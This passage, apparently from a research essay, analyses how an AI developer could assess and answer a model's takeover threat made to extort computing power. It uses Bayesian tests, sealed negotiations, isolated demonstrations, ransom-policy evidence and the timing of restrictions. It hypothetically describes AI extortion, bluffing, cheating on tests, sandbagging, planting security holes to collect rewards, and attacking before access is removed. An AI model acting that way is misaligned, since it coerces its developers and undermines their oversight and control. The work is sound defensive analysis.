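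The referee can also be wrong. If it judged both strong and weak models correctly 90% of the time, a verdict of "strong" would raise the company's estimate from 5% to 32%, and a verdict of "weak" would cut it to 0.6%. But no referee has ever judged a takeover threat, so nobody could check the 90% figure. The company would do better to ask the referee something narrower, such as whether the AI showed it a working route out of the building's network.

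### Negotiating with secrets on both sides

The research agenda for trading with misaligned AIs raises the problem of revealing secrets during negotiations and suggests a solution. Each side would appoint a delegate it trusts, probably an AI. The delegates would exchange secrets in a sealed environment and announce only the terms they had agreed. The organisers would then destroy the environment and wipe the delegates' memories.

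In the agenda's example, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over. The developers reveal defences that it hadn't considered, and both sides settle on an estimate closer to 5%, so the AI gets a smaller share. Rational parties would want this exchange if neither could misuse what it learned.

The terms would still reveal a lot, as the agenda acknowledges. In the earlier bargaining example, a strong AI wouldn't accept less than 48% of the stake, while a weak one would accept 4%. If the delegates announced a deal at 48%, the company would know that its AI was strong and could start looking for the reason. Binding the company to the deal beforehand would help, but the company would then have to accept whatever its delegate decided.

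The company would need a delegate clever enough to understand the AI's evidence and certain not to side with the AI, but the most capable candidate might be another copy of the same model. The delegate would also bring a description of the company's defences to the meeting, and if any of it leaked, it could help the AI take over.

The AI has reason to be suspicious too, since the company controls almost everything it sees and could stage a fake negotiation to learn its secrets. The agenda proposes that developers adopt a public policy of never doing this, and follow it long enough that their track record would be hard to fake. But developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model could reasonably wonder whether the negotiation was another test.

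Pan suggests telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, even if it isn't, so that taking part reveals nothing. This could help a company that opens talks with a model it suspects of being misaligned, but it comes too late once a model has made a threat.

A perfect room would remove the risk of the AI giving away its secrets, but the AI's delegate would still have to prove that the secrets were real. The delegate would also have the same trouble proving what would happen late in a takeover.

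### What the company can check now

Pan also distinguishes between things that humans can verify as soon as an AI provides them and things that they can verify only later. Evidence of the AI's misalignment is usually in the first group. If the model says that it planted a hidden weakness in some code, engineers can inspect the code. An end to sandbagging on easily checked tasks is also in the first group, because humans can see the model solve problems it used to fail. Better work on vague research questions might take years to assess, and humans can check a promise not to take over only by waiting.

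The company's model offers such a promise in exchange for computing power. Even a perfect demonstration of the model's strength wouldn't make the promise easier to check, and if anything would show that the promise matters more.

The model could make its restraint easier to check by giving up some of its means of takeover. It might reveal a security hole, which the company could verify and close. But the company couldn't confirm that no others remained. In the example with three holes, the model would still have a 91% chance of keeping at least one of the other two.

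Pan sees some hope for promises that take time to check. An AI may keep a promise if it thinks humans might find out that it hadn't, and engineers can use a few confirmed examples of bad behaviour to train better monitors. The company could also use the model only long enough to train a more trustworthy replacement. All of this works better the less the AI knows about the company's monitoring, and a model that does much of the company's research may know a great deal about it.

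### The danger of asking for proof

A manager who tells the model to prove its threat may provoke a real attack. The model could treat the challenge as permission, and some demonstrations are harmful in themselves. If the company asks the model to show that it can copy itself to an outside server, a successful demonstration leaves a copy there. Staff may also give the model new tools or connections to make the demonstration possible.

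A policy of taking only proven threats seriously would create a similar danger, because an AI that expected people to ignore unproven threats would have a reason to cause damage they couldn't ignore.

A demonstration also gives the AI practice. Holmes notes that a secret weapon is likely to perform badly, and might not work at all, if its owners have never used it in realistic conditions. An AI's plan for takeover has probably not been tested that way either. A demonstration would show the AI which alarms go off and how fast people react. If practice raised its chance of success at each of five independent steps from 70% to 80%, its chance of completing all five would nearly double, from 17% to 33%.

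Practice could also help the company, because a model that sincerely overestimated itself might fail and drop its threat. But Barkan and colleagues found that models stayed overconfident even after failing repeatedly, so the company shouldn't rely on this.

### A safer request

The company can reduce these dangers by asking for a narrow, harmless demonstration. Suppose the model claims it can get into the protected research network. Engineers could build an isolated replica of that network, with no real data or outside connection, and put a random 20-digit number on its best-protected machine. They would generate the number without any software the model helps run. A separate copy of the model would then try to read the number. A guess would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right, so if the copy reported the correct number, it must have reached the machine or found a leak.

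The company should delete that copy afterwards and keep the records out of future training, so that the model that made the threat learns as little as possible from the attempt. It should ask outside experts to watch, and agree with them beforehand when to stop. It should not give the model new access to real systems for taking part. If the model says its route depends on something it found during its work, the copy will need the relevant notes, and the company may be able to learn the secret from them without a demonstration.

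If a model claims to have a hidden copy on an outside server, the company should ask where the copy is instead of asking the model to show what the copy can do. Engineers could safely check the location with the server's owner. But a model with only one hidden copy would lose it by answering, so it would probably refuse.

A success in the isolated network would show that the model has the skill to enter a network like the company's, and the engineers could then fix the weaknesses it had used. It wouldn't show that the model could avoid detection by real defenders or keep control after gaining it, or that it would attack if refused.

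Suppose half of strong models would accept the request and succeed, while the other half would refuse in order to protect their secrets. Of the weak models, 80% would refuse, 18% would try and fail, and 2% would succeed. A success would raise the chance that the model is strong from 5% to 57%. A refusal would lower it only to about 3%. That drop wouldn't change the best offer for humans who value a takeover at −5 or for those who value it at −50.

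## Paying an empty threat and dismissing a real one

The company eventually has to answer the request for computing power, probably while it is still unsure whether its model could take over. It might grant the request to an AI too weak to carry out its threat, or refuse a strong one and lose control.

### What each mistake costs

Here, "paying" means offering 48% of the stake, which satisfied both types of AI in the earlier bargaining example. "Refusing" means offering 4%, which satisfied only the weak type.

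If humans value a takeover at −5, they lose 0.44 of the stake by paying a weak AI and 3.20 by refusing a strong one. They should therefore pay once the chance that the AI is strong exceeds about 12%.

That threshold applies only if paying has no later consequences. But a payment, especially of computing power, may make the AI more dangerous. If the payment gave an AI of either type a 5% chance of taking over later, humans would lose another 0.28 on average, and the threshold would rise to about 20%.

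Paying also shows this AI and others that threats work. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion succeeds, points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages other extortionists. Ignoring the danger from the computing power, if each payment led to one more payment of the same size to a weak AI, the threshold would be about 24%. If it led to two more, the threshold would be 36%.

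### When a test decides the matter

Suppose the company ignores these later consequences and thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is strong. Without more evidence, it should refuse. It then finds a test that 80% of strong models and 10% of weak ones pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 40 of the 50 strong ones would pass, along with 95 of the 950 weak ones. If the company's model passes, the chance that it is strong therefore rises to about 30%, and the company should pay. If the model fails, the chance falls to about 1%, and the company should still refuse.

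Now suppose that weak models can cheat, so that 60% of them pass. A model that passes then has only about a 7% chance of being strong. The company should refuse to pay whether or not the model passes, so the test doesn't help it decide. With the other numbers unchanged, a pass justifies paying only if fewer than about 31% of weak models pass.

The right response also depends on how bad people think a takeover would be.

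| Value of a takeover | Threshold for paying | Honest test: pass (30%) | Honest test: fail (1.2%) | With cheating: pass (7%) | With cheating: fail (2.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| −5 | 12% | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| −50 | 1.4% | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

An honest test can change the decision of anyone who values a takeover at about −1.4 to −62. With cheating, the range shrinks to about −10 to −28. People outside the range would make the same decision whatever the result, so two managers who disagree about how bad a takeover would be may also disagree about whether the test is worth running.

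### What further checking is worth

For people who value a takeover at −5, refusing immediately is worth 0.778 on average and running the honest test first is worth 0.864. The test is therefore worth up to 0.086 of the stake to them.

If weak models can cheat, the company can recover some of this value by reading the transcripts. Suppose 10% of weak models pass honestly and another 50% would pass by cheating, but reviewers catch 80% of the cheaters. Only 20% of weak models then pass, so a model that passes has a 17% chance of being strong, which is enough to justify paying. The review is worth about 0.044 of the stake.

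All this takes time, and a strong AI might attack before the company has finished. That shouldn't be a major worry for people who value a takeover at −5, because without the test they would have refused and a strong AI would have attacked anyway. For them, running the honest test is better than refusing immediately as long as a strong AI has less than about a 67% chance of attacking before the result arrives.

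People who value a takeover at −50 would otherwise have given in to the threat immediately, so they have much more to lose by waiting. They should run the test only if that chance is below about 6%. A deadline in the AI's message therefore gives them a much better reason to hurry, although a bluffing AI can set a deadline as easily as a strong AI can.

### The Armada Collective

Extortionists have made money from threats they apparently never carried out. In March 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective began emailing businesses, threatening to knock them offline by flooding their networks with traffic unless they paid 10 to 50 bitcoin, then about $4,600 to $23,000. *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016) reports that the emails reached more than 100 existing and potential customers of Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks. Neither Cloudflare nor the other security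 firms it consulted could find any attack that followed, although nearly all the targets that Cloudflare knew of had refused to pay.

Prince says the group still collected hundreds of thousands of dollars. An analyst at Chainalysis, which traces bitcoin payments, put the total more cautiously at over $100,000. In *DDoS Extortion* (2016), Bambenek also considers the threats almost always empty, but says extortionists occasionally launched small attacks while threatening larger ones.

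The emails probably worked because an earlier group with the same name had carried out its threats. Even that group had exaggerated, claiming it could send 500 gigabits of traffic per second when security firms never saw more than 60. The new group claimed it could send 1,000 and encouraged its targets to look up the name. After Cloudflare exposed the new group, targets received more empty threats signed "Lizard Squad", almost certainly from the same group, according to Softpedia's *Armada Collective Copycats Now Posing as Lizard Squad in DDoS Extortion Scheme* (2016).

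A weak AI could use the reputation of other AIs in the same way, for instance by reminding the company what 700 agents did to Hugging Face. The company should ask what this particular model has done.

Prince also noticed that the group had told several targets to send the same amount to the same bitcoin address. The group couldn't tell which targets had paid, so it couldn't spare them. The company can make a similar check by asking which copy of the model would attempt the takeover and how that copy would know whether the company had paid. If the model forgets each conversation, the copy that made the threat may never find out. Other copies might still attempt a takeover, but then paying wouldn't prevent it.

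### Whether ransoms lead to more kidnappings

Much of the evidence on whether concessions encourage threats comes from kidnappings. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they don't make concessions; the rest of the European Union; and an overlapping group of ten countries known for making concessions. Its statistical model allowed the underlying rate of kidnappings to change over time and estimated how much kidnappers' successes in negotiations added to that rate.

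These successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Sandler describes giving in as "trading one for one", because kidnappers take roughly one more hostage for each one they release in a deal. He also says that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*).

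By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It uses a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137).

These totals don't account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, suggests that this might explain why Americans and Britons appear so often. But he notes that kidnappers often take whoever is available, which would make nationality less important. Loertscher and Milton, whose 2015 study he discusses, found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality.

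Both findings could be right, because they concern different quantities. New America counts the people kidnappers actually took, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more people kidnappers would have taken if governments had made more concessions. Nobody can observe that second number directly, so the estimate depends on their model. The countries' behaviour also differed less than their policies. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8% for the ten countries known for conceding.

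There is less doubt that refusing to pay can be terrible for the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25% of the Americans and 33% of the Britons. The groups' hostility to the United States may explain part of the gap.

Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers than that refusing deters them, though he admits he is on "soft ground". Kidnappers may not know a government's policy or believe it, and they may want publicity more than money. When Brazil released prisoners in exchange for diplomats, guerrillas raised their demands from 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969 to 70 for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate. Argentina's government refused too, so guerrillas turned to companies and eventually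 demanded tens of millions of dollars. Kidnappings declined most where the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their organisations.

It is also uncertain whether ransoms make the recipients more dangerous. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Lohse and Nyga, who compared two armed groups in West Africa. After two ransom payments to one group, its attacks briefly became more frequent or more intense. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Paying Terrorist Ransoms* describes an earlier review whose three case studies found no consistent relationship between ransoms and attacks. Computing power could strengthen an AI more directly than money strengthens kidnappers, because the AI can immediately use it to run more copies of itself.

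### How AI threats differ from kidnappings

Copies of a model share the same training, so if one copy concludes that its developer gives in to threats, thousands of others may reach the same conclusion from the same information. Other kidnappers, by contrast, have to hear about a ransom before it can encourage them. News that the developer gave in could also enter the training data of later models. However, the developer can retrain or stop using a model that has learned that threats work, which no government can do to a kidnapper.

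The loss may also be final. A government that refuses to pay for one hostage survives to benefit from its reputation for refusing when kidnappers take the next, but that reputation would be useless after a successful AI takeover.

A real threat may also come only once. Suppose companies refuse 200 takeover threats and suffer no harm. If all the threats came from similar models, this would be good evidence that fewer than about 1.5% of such threats were real. But it would be weak evidence about the next, more capable model, whose threat might be the first real one. By then the companies would also be used to refusing.

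### A policy of refusing every threat

A public policy of refusal would discourage bluffs, especially from an AI that is good at predicting human behaviour. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, some people argue that the side worse at prediction can benefit by committing first, because the other side will notice and adjust.

However, an extortionist can also commit first. In an example from the same analysis, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse, she should leave him alone. If Bob knows that Alice will press the button unless he pays, he should pay. The analysis finds no obvious solution even when each can predict the other perfectly.

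Both sides might also commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two AIs that can bind themselves to bargaining rules before they negotiate. If one is committed to getting 50% of a resource and the other to getting 70%, they can't agree, and each turns to its outside option, which may be conflict. The rules can be conditional, so an AI could insist on 50% in general but ask for everything if it can prove that the other will accept. An AI may also avoid learning about the other's commitments to show that those commitments can't influence it, but DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because both may do it.

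DiGiovanni's model assumes that neither AI has private information and leaves out reputation, so it applies to the company only by analogy. But the company faces a similar danger of incompatible commitments. If it has committed to offering no more than 4% of the stake and a strong AI won't take less than 48%, they will fight even if both later wish they had been more flexible. The company could also copy the idea of closing a channel by sending every threat to a security team with no power to grant requests. The team would still have to pass on any evidence that the AI was strong.

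A takeover threat also differs from Alice's because a successful takeover would give the AI what it wants, whereas Alice gains nothing by pressing the button. If attempting a takeover is worth more to a strong AI than continuing its job, it will attack after a refusal even if it never committed itself to doing so. A policy of always refusing removes the AI's only peaceful way to get more than its job gives it.

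*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by what would have happened by default. A weak AI that would otherwise have kept working is extorting a payment, while a strong AI that would otherwise have attacked is offering something closer to a trade, since both sides may be better off with a deal. The company can't be sure which it faces, so it can't just follow a rule of refusing extortion and accepting trade.

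Suppose 10,000 models make threats, 500 of them are strong, and a company pays every model that passes the earlier test. If weak models don't cheat, the company pays 400 strong models, saving 3.20 each time, and 950 weak ones, wasting 0.44 each time. This is better than fixed refusal unless the policy encourages enough bluffs to roughly triple the number of weak models making threats. For comparison, the highest estimate in the kidnapping study by Brandt and colleagues was an 87% increase. But if weak models can cheat their way to a 60% pass rate, fixed refusal is better even if no extra models make threats.

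One company's refusal policy may also just move the problem elsewhere, as happened in Argentina. If the developer always refuses, an AI could threaten a customer that depends on it or an employee with the right password. The policy should therefore cover everyone who could give the AI what it demands, and it would work better if other developers adopted it too.

### Fair terms for an AI that has made no threat

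A developer that refuses to give in to threats can still make offers to AIs that haven't made any. For example, it could promise all its models that it will look into their objections to certain tasks and reward them for reporting security problems.

Supporters of such offers think they would reduce the number of threats. In the earlier example, a weak AI whose job was worth 15 to it did better to make a threat if the company was more than 21% likely to give in. Better terms that made the job worth 30 would raise that threshold to 43%. They wouldn't deter the strong type, because a surprise attack was worth 60 to it. Carlsmith makes the related point that people often have the strongest reasons to seek power by violent or destructive means when their cooperative options are most oppressive.

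A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal argues that some schemers would need only a tiny fraction of future resources, so failing to make them a believable offer would waste a great opportunity.

One objection to paying is that AIs may learn to appear dangerous to get better offers. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal worries that an early schemer could lie about the danger from its successor to get a larger payment, which could slow AI progress unnecessarily. Rewards for admitting misalignment could similarly encourage aligned models to confess falsely. Another commenter suggests paying something for a confession but more for compelling evidence. That reduces the problem, though a small reward could still attract false confessions.

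*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives some support for making offers early. Giving in to extortion encourages people to threaten harm, while successful bargaining encourages them to trade. An AI also has more to lose by threatening a company that is generally cooperative. The argument is weaker if the offer depends on how dangerous the AI claims to be, because the AI then gains by exaggerating, as it would if it had made a threat.

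The company should therefore make every model the same offer before any of them makes a threat, and base each reward on what the model provides rather than on its supposed power. If a model makes a threat, the company could suspend the offer, but cancelling it permanently would be riskier because the model would then have less reason not to attack.

The company might also be tempted to pretend to meet the model's demands, since it controls much of what the model sees. Threats are less attractive when the target can fake compliance. But if models found out about the deception, they would have little reason to believe the company's fair offers either.

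### Measures that help either way

Some measures are worth taking whether the AI is strong or weak. The company could take away the AI's access to passwords it doesn't need, keep backups it can't reach, and require human approval before it sends anything outside the company. These measures could prevent a takeover if the AI is strong, and if it is weak, the company loses some useful work and time.

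Suppose security measures cut a strong AI's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. If the company then refused without running a test, the outcome would be worth 0.865 on average to people who value a takeover at −5, before counting the cost of the measures. Running the honest test without improving security would give them almost exactly the same value. Weak models can't undo the benefit of better security by cheating. The smallest offer a strong AI would accept also falls from 48% of the stake to 24%.

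Much of the work has to be done before a threat is made. In one scenario from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI tells an engineer, Bob, to connect it to the internet or it will kill him if it takes over by some other route. The threat fails if Bob can destroy the AI, so he should make sure in advance that he can. Even then, someone might later run another version of the same system, which could carry out the threat.

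Bob could also make a counterthreat. Suppose he has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in response to hers, pressing her button will cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The company could similarly promise to delete any model that attempts a takeover, but Carlsmith advises great caution about punishing AIs, for both moral and practical reasons. Removing the model's access reduces its chance of success even if the threat of deletion wouldn't deter it.

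Outside evaluators can check the company's judgement, and they should investigate the AI's conduct as well as its power. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, by Barron and Guo, models an employer who deals with a series of workers. A worker can shirk, then demand pay by threatening to tell the others that the employer cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation entirely, but investigating the worker's effort can deter them. Although an AI's threat to seize control is different from a worker's threat to accuse an employer, evidence that a model has been sabotaging its work should make the company more suspicious of its promises.

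The company may also need outsiders because a model could demand things the company has no authority to grant. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people alive today can't commit the resources of the far future. A commenter adds that technology companies lack the political and moral authority to negotiate for their government or for humanity. If a model's demands go beyond the company's own property, the company should bring in the government before answering.

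The company should pay only for something it can check immediately, such as a report of a security hole. A weak AI then provides something useful, and a strong one may give up part of its power. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* classifies payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Payments that offer both freedom and influence are the most likely to help the AI attempt a takeover. Computing power that the AI can use as it likes comes close to offering both, so a reward with little lasting influence would be safer.

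Even rewards for reporting security holes can backfire. A model that writes the company's software could plant a hole and then collect the reward for reporting it. The company could reduce this risk by paying only for holes in code the model had never been able to change.

### When restrictions could provoke an attack

Restricting a strong AI can provoke it to attack while it is still able to. The danger is greatest with an AI that could attempt a takeover but currently prefers to keep working. If the AI would attack anyway once the company refused its demands, the company has less to lose by restricting it.

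In an earlier example, an attempt with a 30% chance of success was worth 18 to the model. If its job is worth 20, it will carry on working. Now suppose the company announces that it will remove much of the model's access next month, reducing the job's value to 10. The model would do better to attack before the access is removed.

If the company instead removes the access immediately, the model's chance of success might fall to 15%. An attempt would then be worth only 1.5, and the model would prefer even the less attractive job. The company should therefore use systems the model can't read to prepare the restrictions, then apply the most important ones first and all at once. The worst approach would be to tighten access gradually while the model can follow the changes in its email.

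The company may not be able to restrict the model immediately if the model already has copies elsewhere or runs systems that people depend on, such as a hospital's. In that case, the company could first make the model's remaining work more attractive. In the example, terms that kept the job's value at 20 would remove the reason to attack. Carlsmith warns that rewards can conflict with efforts to restrict an AI's options, so these terms shouldn't include the computing power or access the company is trying to take away.
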